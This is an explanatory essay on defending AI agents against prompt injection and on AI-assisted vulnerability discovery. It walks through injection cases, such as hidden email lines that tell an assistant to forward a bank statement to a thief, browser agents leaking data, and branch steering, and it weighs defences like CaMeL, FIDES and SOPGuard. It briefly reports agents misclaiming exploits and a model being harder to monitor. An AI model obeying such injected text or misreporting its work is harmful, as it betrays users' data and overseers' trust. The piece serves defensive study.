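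Merveille didn't name the company, there is no second source, and his employer sells protection against such attacks, so the story may be exaggerated. It is technically plausible, though. The agent read text from strangers and had the authority to change what the company recorded, so it was open to injection like any other agent with that access, even though its job was security. If it had only been able to raise alarms, the attackers might have stopped it from raising them, but their connections would still have been in the logs for somebody to find.

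### Depending on a guard that ages

The claim that guard models need endless retraining is true, and even the vendors agree. Zabihi presents constant updates as a selling point, and Lakera says that its classifiers need continuous work as attacks change. On its own, this is a weak objection, because antivirus programs also need constant new virus definitions and aren't considered failures for it.

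The risk from an ageing guard model depends largely on what the vendor lets the assistant do. A parameterised query written in 2010 still stops SQL injection today without maintenance, but a guard model that nobody has retrained since 2024 has probably not been trained on many of the attacks now in circulation. That is a nuisance if the assistant can only summarise public pages, but if the vendor has let it send payments because the guard seemed reliable, every delay in retraining puts money at risk.

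This kind of dependence can develop without anyone deciding on it. When a guard performs well, the vendor may remove some of the confirmations that users found tiresome, and users may stop checking what the assistant does. Removing the guard would then require people to relearn habits they have lost. Claude Code's auto mode is a step in this direction.

A guard can also become less effective when a product update replaces the model it was tuned to, even if attackers don't change their methods. The new model may be harder to monitor than its predecessors, as OpenAI has reported of GPT-6 Astra.

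### Where the chain can end

A chain of guards can end at a component that the attacker's words can't influence. Suppose an agent can pay bills, and the bank's software rejects any payment that would take the agent's total for the day above $50. An injection may lead the agent to try to pay a stranger $5,000 it doesn't owe, and the guard model may approve the payment. The bank's software would still reject it. That software needs no guard against clever wording because it only compares the total with the limit. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) cites an experiment consistent with this, in which an adaptive attacker faced nine defence configurations. All the defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter that applied fixed rules to the output held.

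Such a rule protects only against what it covers, as the gap in Copilot's link filter showed. It can also enforce a bad decision that a text has persuaded a model to make. In the design by He and Yu, the last component is a program that carries out a change only if enough genuine votes support it. No text can forge the votes' digital signatures, but a text can persuade the models to cast real votes for a harmful change. The program therefore needs no further guard against forgery, but to block harmful changes it would need a rule of its own, such as never deleting the last backup.

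Asking a person to confirm the agent's actions doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because an attacker who controls the agent may also control the explanation that the person reads before clicking "approve". For a payment, confirmation works best when the screen shows the recipient and amount directly from the payment order, so that the user can check them without relying on the agent's description.

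Where no fixed rule can exclude a harm, someone eventually has to accept some risk of it instead of adding another guard. For example, no program can check whether a summary is fair, so a person who lets an assistant summarise newsletters accepts that one of them may occasionally slant the result. Another guard might make this rarer, but at some point the improvement is not worth the expense. For payments, a fixed rule can cap the loss. With the $50 limit, an attacker who gets past every model can take at most $50 a day by this route, so the user and the bank can decide in advance whether to accept that.

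## What protection does not depend on a model's judgement?

A spending cap is easy to enforce because a program only has to compare two numbers. Rules are harder to write for most of what an assistant does with email and documents. Suppose a user says, "Find the address in Bob's email and send him the report." Bob gives his new address in a long message with other people's replies quoted underneath. Someone in that thread has hidden two hostile lines in a reply. One tells the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to thief@example.net, and the other claims that thief@example.net is Bob's new address.

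Training and guard models make an ordinary assistant less likely to follow hostile text, but the outcome still depends on the attacker's wording. Other designs leave part of the decision to ordinary program code, which checks facts such as where the text came from.

### A reader that cannot act

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, connects them and stores outside text under names such as $VAR1, so the privileged model can refer to the text without reading it.

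Bob's email would go through four steps:

1. The privileged model asks for Bob's email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for the address in $VAR1. The controller puts this question to the quarantined model, along with the email, and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to send the report to $VAR2.
4. The controller fills in the stored address and sends the report.

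The bank statement is safe, however persuasive the instruction to forward it, because the instruction reaches only a model that can't send anything. This holds as long as the controller never shows the quarantined model's text to the privileged one. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

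The false address still gets through, because if the quarantined model picks out thief@example.net, the controller sends the report there. The assistant has taken the steps the user wanted, but with an address the attacker supplied. Willison hadn't noticed this flaw, but he called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

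### CaMeL: a plan written before anyone opens the email

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out the flaw and proposed CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design using a task much like this one. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Bob's email, it might look like this:

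```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
report  = get_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The plan is complete before the software opens the email, so the email can't add a step that forwards the bank statement. An interpreter, which is a program that runs code step by step, then carries out the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and values derived from others inherit their labels:

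| Value | Source | Can the attacker have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | A message from outside | Yes |
| `address` | Derived from `email` | Yes |
| `report` | The user's own files | No |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching an email is always allowed, but sending one is allowed only if the recipient is trusted, for example because the user has approved that address before. The thief's address came from an untrusted email and the user hasn't approved it, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user for approval.

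Bob's real new address would trigger the same question, since it came from the same email. The interpreter can't determine which address is genuine. It only prevents the report from going to an unapproved address automatically, so the user still has to recognise the right one.

The labels work rather like Hardy's capabilities, because permission depends on the particular value as well as on what the assistant as a whole may do. Separating the quarantined model from the planning model also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's own device, and the company that hosts the planning model would never receive the email.

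### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL offers "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". CaMeL uses information-flow control, which restricts how data may move through a system. In the Microsoft paper *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain that if the labels and policies are correct, such designs block every tool call that violates the policy, though a person may then approve it. The researchers assume that the user, the planning model and the tools can be trusted, so the guarantee does not cover an attack such as BragJack, which gives commands through the user's own channel.

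Debenedetti and colleagues also say that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. But Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and a similar Microsoft design, FIDES, reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 30 per cent. These designs also use more tokens, so they cost more to run. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the extra processing can make them too slow for agents that have to respond quickly.

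The 30 per cent figure is somewhat unfair to them. Researchers had counted a task as failed if the protected agent needed any human approval, but had put no limit on the approvals an unprotected agent might need. Kolluri and colleagues propose a measure that states the allowance:

```
TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each / all tasks
```

Suppose a protected agent completes 50 of 100 tasks without approval and another 25 after one approval each. It scores 50 per cent at *k* = 0 and 75 per cent at *k* = 1. Real products already ask for approval before many consequential actions, so the 75 per cent figure may be closer to what users would experience.

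### Getting by with fewer approvals

FIDES can label data with a list of people who may read it. When a text draws on two sources, only people on both lists may read the result:

```
readers of the report:          user, Bob, Clara
readers of the sales figures:   user, Clara, Dev
readers of a text using both:   user, Clara
```

The program then allows an email only if all its recipients may read everything in it. If someone has already shared the report with Bob's new address, the program can send it there without asking the user, even though the address came from an untrusted email. Nobody has shared the report with the thief's address, so the program blocks the message or asks the user.

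FIDES also lets the planning model read an untrusted email when the plan depends on it. From then on, the program treats the planner's context as untrusted and restricts the planner's actions. PRUDENTIA, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, takes these restrictions into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse an email before the model reads it, so that the program treats the text as trusted. If a friend emails a to-do list with ten items that would each need approval, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each item.

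In their AgentDojo tests, basic information-flow control reduced approvals by up to a third without lowering task completion. PRUDENTIA needed up to about half as many approvals as FIDES, and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks with no approvals. The team assumed that people would approve the actions needed to complete a task, and counted approvals only in tests without attacks. Endorsing the whole of Bob's email could be dangerous, because the user would also be vouching for any hidden text in it.

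Other designs try to track the influence of untrusted text more precisely. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), NeuroTaint follows that influence through both models and ordinary code, while Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted text has influenced sensitive inputs to a tool, such as a recipient. Precision matters because a program that treats everything written after it reads an email as untrusted will soon request approval constantly. But some methods use a language model to work out what influenced what, so their protection still depends on a model's judgement.

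### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler test, based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

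An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. Sending Bob the report does need all three, so a developer would have to restrict one of them:

| Restricted property | What the assistant may do | Result with the hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read only messages from trusted senders | Fails if Bob is trusted, because the hostile reply is quoted in his message |
| B | Work without access to private data | Nothing to steal, but no report to send |
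| C | Send only to approved recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Nothing goes to the thief without approval |

Restricting C is the only practical choice here, and it leads to much the same check as CaMeL's. The rule is coarser than CaMeL, but a developer can apply it to an existing product without building an interpreter. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the open web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files.

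Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still make mistakes or give false information, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Meta hopes that AI agents might eventually do the supervising. That would reduce interruptions, but protection would again depend on a fallible model, where the rule now requires a person or another reliable check.

### Limiting which sites an agent can use

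Google limits which websites its browser agent can use in a task. Parker describes Chrome as designed to keep two lists for each session, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites it may both read and act on. The browser doesn't send the model any frames from unlisted sites, even when they are embedded in a page. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

The choice of sites still depends on a model, a variant of Chrome's action critic, though the browser can then enforce the limits. Another check, which relies on code alone, requires web addresses that the model generates to be known and public. This should stop an attacker from hiding private data in a newly invented address.

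If the user keeps both the email and the report online, Chrome would have to let the agent use the mail site and the document site. An instruction to send the bank statement to the thief's website should fail, because that site is unrelated to the task. But the attack with the false address needs no other site, because the agent can email the thief from the user's own account. Chrome then depends on the confirmation it is supposed to request before the agent sends a message. For banks and medical sites, Chrome uses a fixed list to decide when to ask. For messages and purchases, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

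SOPGuard extends the same-origin policy to what an agent remembers. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first built SOPBench, a benchmark to measure the problem that Roesner and Kohlbrenner had demonstrated. It combines ten kinds of page that hold private data, such as banking and pharmacy pages, with five kinds where that data could leak, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are artificial copies. The agent handles private data on one page, then does a harmless task on another page that contains an injected request for that data.

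ChatGPT Atlas leaked the requested data in 99 of 150 runs with handwritten injections. Perplexity Comet also leaked data with each of the three models tested. In a separate test without an attacker, the user asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on that page. The page contained a frame from another site, and the agent copied private data out of the frame every time.

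Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, where it works in three steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the site it came from.
2. When the agent produces new text from that data, the text inherits the labels.
3. When the agent tries to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's site. If any differ, it asks the user for permission.

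This reduced the violation rate to zero on the standard benchmark. The agent's task performance did not change significantly, though tasks took 2 to 6 per cent longer. Five injection detectors did less well on the same kinds of pages. WebSentinel, for example, caught nearly all the hostile pages but flagged 6 to 44 per cent of harmless ones, depending on the site.

SOPGuard isn't fully independent of the model, because the agent's own model identifies which earlier data a new text came from. The team wrote injections to make the model leave out the private source. The best of these raised the violation rate slightly, but took many more attempts to develop. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so the zero violation rate doesn't account for users who would approve a theft.

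SOPGuard protects data that moves between sites, but it has no rule about who receives an email. If the agent copies the report from a document site into an email, SOPGuard requires permission, whether the recipient is Bob or the thief. If the report is already in the mailbox, SOPGuard doesn't require permission, because all the data belongs to the mail site.

### Approval by habit

All these designs eventually ask the user about something. Willison warned in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The 93 per cent approval rate in Claude Code does not by itself show that this has happened, though people often cite it as evidence. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, and a high approval rate shows inattention only if people also approve things they should refuse.

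Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or deny every action. Another first set rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private data), and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. These are some of their approval rates when the assistant asked:

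| Action nobody had requested | Asked about every action | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

People who set their own rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 per cent in the group that was asked every time. They did worse partly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. The comparison isn't exact, since people who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt, and Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment. Still, both groups let through many actions that nobody had requested.

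Nearly all the participants allowed the phone call but far fewer allowed the public post, so they weren't approving everything blindly. They seem to have judged actions by whether they looked helpful, which is a poor way to catch an attack designed to look helpful. The experiment included no prompt injections, and it took only about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after months of daily use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to get work done rather than growing trust.

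Users can also switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both problems). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a technical command on a single line.

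Information-flow control could make approval prompts more useful as well as less frequent. For Bob's report, the program could show the full address and add, "This address comes from an email, and you have never written to it before." It can take both facts from its own records. A tired user might still approve the message, though. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

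### What the rules leave open

These rules can't ensure that a summary is true. If the user asks what Bob wants, the quarantined model reads the thread and the program displays its answer. Hostile text in the thread could insert a false claim that Bob's company has a new bank account. The assistant hasn't sent or changed anything, so no policy applies until the user acts on the false information. Willison describes a variant in which the assistant shows users a scrambled copy of their own data and tells them to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey.

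Permitted actions can also do harm if an attacker chooses details such as the recipient or amount. If the policy allows emails to anyone in the address book, the thief may be a former colleague still listed there. If it allows payments below $50, it won't block payment of a false invoice for $45.

Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison says that after two decades of work on application security, he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Most households can't be expected to do better, so vendors will have to supply sensible defaults. Yan used a language model to sort tools into categories such as "delete" and "spend", so that one rule could cover many tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, the system missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a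 security boundary on its own.

The hardest requests are those whose plan depends on what the agent reads. An agent can plan "send Bob the report" from the request alone, but it has to read Bob's email to plan "do whatever Bob asks in his email". CaMeL can't build a new plan from the email's contents, while FIDES and PRUDENTIA must either restrict later actions or get the user's endorsement.

### How much usefulness is lost

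Critics can reasonably object that people want to hand an agent a vague task and let it work out the details, and that such limits prevent this. The objection is strongest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents, where the planner has to allow for many possible screens before the agent acts. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

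The plans also contained about 40 branches, points where the program chooses between prepared steps, and 24 of those choices depended on a model's answer. Hostile text on the screen can't add a step, but it might influence which prepared step the program takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested COBRA, an agent designed with this problem in mind, on 361 tasks. COBRA completed 37 to 39 per cent of them, with up to five attempts at each, and cost 33 to 63 cents per task in model charges. Few people would give their routine work to an agent that fails at more than half of it, though these completion rates don't show how much of the failure is due to the security design.

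The objection is much weaker for ordinary tasks with predictable steps. SOPGuard and basic information-flow control caused no measurable loss of completed tasks. The loss of up to 30 per cent applies when the agent gets no human help. AI guards can also reduce task completion, and one detector halved it in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

A vendor can also set different limits for different requests. An assistant asked to send Bob the report could follow a fixed plan and ask the user one question if Bob's address is new. If asked to deal with the whole inbox, it could read everything and draft replies, but leave the user to send them.

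## Can AI-run defence keep pace with attackers over the years?

Vendors have to keep retraining their guard models, and attackers get better AI to help them every year. Four tests help to decide whether a defence is sustainable, meaning that the people who run it can keep it up without falling behind:

1. Risk should fall for a constant effort. If a vendor spends the same amount on defence each year, its users should become safer.
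2. A round of defence should cost less than the attack it stops. A round consists of finding a weakness, fixing it and delivering the fix, and the comparison is with what victims would otherwise have lost.
3. Fixes should reach ordinary users before attackers exploit the weakness.
4. The product should fail safely. When the AI defence misses an attack or stops working, the damage should stay small.

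The results depend on the kind of weakness. An engineer can fix a flaw in ordinary code once and confirm that the old attack fails. Developers can only make a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, and they have to measure that likelihood again for each new version. The EchoLeak attack needed both kinds of weakness, a model that obeyed instructions in an email and a link filter with a gap in it.

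### What AI has found in ordinary code

The first large public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 28 collections of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched none of the six that were in programs written in C, a language in which small mistakes with memory are often dangerous.

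DARPA also reported that the finalists found 86 per cent of the flaws and patched 68 per cent, up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. The counts on the slides give lower figures for the final, 77 and 61 per cent. The counts would match DARPA's percentages if the total were 63 flaws, so the organisers may have removed seven from the total. Each successful task cost about $152. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found another 83 flaws in important software by March 2026, in return for bonuses of up to $10,000 per project.

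Google uses separate AI systems to find and repair software flaws. Big Sleep searches for unknown flaws, and in 2025 it found one in the database program SQLite that Google believed attackers were about to use. In October 2025, Google said it had contributed 72 of CodeMender's repairs to open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and reuse) in six months, and that people had reviewed every one.

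The number of flaws found with AI grew much larger in 2026, when AI companies began giving selected defenders their strongest models before the public could use them. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the safeguards against misuse weren't yet strong enough. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

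In September, OpenAI similarly gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reports. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

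OpenAI's most detailed figures come from a later model built for security work, which it set to search the Linux kernel, the core of Android and other operating systems, in October. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the run. One group of agents picked out the 7 per cent of the code that mattered most, and a second group found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours. Other agents triggered 1,724 of these on test machines. For 948 distinct flaws, the system produced a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* says that the system also generated a patch for each of the 948 flaws, and that using the model cost $1.2 million.

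### Where the work piles up

Finding flaws is now the fast part. Anthropic publishes running totals for its search of open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
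| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

People had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched only about one in eight of those reported to them. The rows don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review.

Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers. In May, several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that repair their own code are faster because they don't have to persuade anyone to accept the fix. In three weeks, business customers used a Claude tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws. With OpenAI's support, the security firm Trail of Bits not only reports flaws but also sends engineers to help maintainers fix them. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet*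 (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 reports across 19 projects in the first week.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, calls the results of Glasswing "a staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with Anthropic's figure of 629. The ledger probably shows fewer because it reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends. He also points out that more than 1,650 entries were duplicates, and that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic.

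The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because few flaws of any origin are exploited. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued this year are on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Garrity's doubts about quality are stronger. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix.

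In October Anthropic stopped insisting on human review of its model's findings and offered to send them directly to open-source maintainers who sign up. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that in a trial, professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 genuine but already known, and one invalid. By contrast, Garrity reports that the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of 34 findings and confirmed six as minor, with nine still undecided. One project can't represent the rest, but it shows how much checking the new service can leave to maintainers, who have the least time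 for it.

A working exploit makes that checking easier, because an engineer can run it and see whether it works, but somebody still has to look closely. In an early run of OpenAI's system, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, and reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the agents' rules and added an independent check for this. Its researchers still review every exploit and patch before they send it on. When the October scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had a patch in the main version of Linux. The kernel's developers show signs of catching up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

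### How long a head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have models of the same strength. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack computer systems. In some of its tests, a model has to break into a simulated company network. One of these attacks takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete such an attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. The simulated networks have no defenders responding to the attack, so a success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run company.

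AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that the length of security tasks models could do unaided was doubling about every eight months. AISI has since described the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as some of the largest it has measured, so the doubling time is probably shorter than eight months.

Both of those models run only on their developers' computers, where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Its safeguards can be trained away, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two of them with earlier closed models:

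| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro falls outside this range on one simulated network, where it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. They were also cheaper. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

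If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against that inference because its results don't show whether open models will repeat the April jumps. The one later test suggests they need longer. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

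Even the longer estimate leaves little time. For a flaw to be harmless when open models can find it, defenders have to finish four jobs first:

```
time to find + verify + patch + install  <  head start

head start of 4 months:  120 days − 90 days = 30 days to install
head start of 7 months:  210 days − 90 days = 120 days to install
```

The 90 days is the time researchers customarily give a maintainer before they publish a flaw. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that defenders find the flaw on the first day. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports had arrived late in that period, so this isn't a fair measure of what maintainers can do in seven months, but a great many known flaws were still open.

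Defenders get a new head start each time a company builds a stronger closed model, because they can use it before attackers have an open model that matches it. If they can repair flaws within that time, they stay ahead indefinitely. If repairs take longer, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows, and attackers can find more of them with each new open model.

Attackers may not have to wait for open models either. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. It took two hours. He had joined OpenAI's programme for defenders by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He reported the flaw and the software's maintainers fixed it, but an attacker might pass the same check.

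### Ordinary code

By the first test, risk should fall, because each repaired flaw leaves attackers one fewer to find. But repairs reduce risk only if attackers would have found the same flaws, and there is some evidence that they would. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, have several times seen AI find a flaw and another researcher then find it independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

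Nobody has shown that a constant defensive effort reduces risk over time, because the effort has grown so much. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to mid-November, or about 490 a month, compared with about 100 a month the year before. The increase could mean that its software is now much safer, or that the software always had far more flaws than anyone knew and still has many more. Developers also keep adding code, some of which will contain new flaws.

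AI defence is cost-effective for widely used code. The Linux run cost about $1,280 per flaw, not counting reviewers' time, and one patch can protect every machine that installs it. A single successful attack can cost more than the whole run. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. AI defence is less cost-effective for a program with a few hundred users, whose flaws may cost as much to find and repair but affect far fewer people.

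The weak point is getting fixes to users. Browser makers do this very quickly. Hackaday reports that in October a researcher showed that anyone could work out the secret keys of a company that vouches for websites' identity. Chrome blocked the company's certificates within two hours and Firefox in under three. Other software takes much longer, and once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and try to exploit it before users update. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one criminal or state operation in which AI turns a new patch into a working attack with no human involved.

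Some devices never get security fixes. In November an attacker put hostile code on the websites of 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC, through a company whose scripts they all used. Hackaday reports that the code sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to attacks on versions of Apple's operating system from 2018 to 2023. Apple had released newer versions long before, but they didn't protect people who hadn't installed them. Microsoft has eased a similar problem for now by extending free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027.

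Code mostly passes the fourth test. If an AI search misses a flaw, the program is no worse than before, and its sandbox and permissions still work. But a faulty patch can break a program or add a new flaw. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets some customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished checking them. Those customers get fixes sooner but bear more of the risk that a fix is wrong.

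### Susceptibility to persuasion

Models have become harder to hijack, but vendors have also increased their effort, as the computing that OpenAI spent on GPT-Red shows. More training doesn't always help. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained agents on a larger collection of injections, and Help Net Security reports that the agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests. The likely reason is that the larger collection was not more varied, since an AI red team may be finding the same injection thousands of times, according to the article's headline.

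A fix for code costs almost nothing to run once it is installed, but a guard model adds a cost to every request. Suppose that one web page in 100,000 contains a hostile injection, that the unguarded assistant would follow 1 per cent of them, and that the guard stops 80 per cent of those. Checking a page costs a tenth of a cent:

```
pages checked per attack stopped = 100,000 / (1% × 80%) = 12.5 million
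cost per attack stopped          = 12.5 million × $0.001 = $12,500
```

That is a lot to pay to protect a calendar, but it may be reasonable for a company's bank account. The prices are invented, but the calculation shows that the guard becomes better value as attacks become more common, and worse value as the main model gets harder to fool. The calculation leaves out deterrence. If vendors removed their guards because attacks were rare, attacks would probably not stay rare.

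Vendors can deliver fixes to models more easily than fixes to code, because they can update a model centrally, even for the owner of an eight-year-old laptop. But the vendor has to know about the attack first, and central control doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Microsoft needed months to fix EchoLeak completely.

Whether the product fails safely depends on how the guard fails. If the guard stops responding, ordinary code can detect this and block the agent's actions until it returns. If the guard approves a hostile action, there is no sign of a failure, and only limits outside the guard, such as a spending cap, can keep the damage small. A vendor that loosens those limits for convenience because its guard scored well no longer meets the fourth test.

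### Optimists, pessimists and the evidence between them

There is a good case that AI-run defence can keep pace where defenders own the code. They can read it in full, while an attacker may have only the finished program. With AI, they can also test each change before release, on a scale human reviewers could not match. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tool has examined more than 30 million code changes, and that human reviewers have confirmed over 70,000 fixes. Owners can also delete code that isn't worth defending. TechSpot notes that most catalogued Linux flaws are minor or affect obsolete parts, and that Linux maintainers have removed a batch of old drivers this year.

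Pessimists reply that an attacker needs only one flaw. If Linux developers repaired 99 per cent of the 948 flaws, nine would remain, each giving complete control of a machine. This asymmetry is real but easy to overstate, because those flaws help only someone who can already run a program on the machine. The attacker therefore needs at least one more way in. Pessimists can also point to the old phones and the running cost of guards. They can add that limits on powerful models hold back defenders too, while a criminal with an open-weight model faces no such limits. OpenAI concedes that limits on Astra hold back defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

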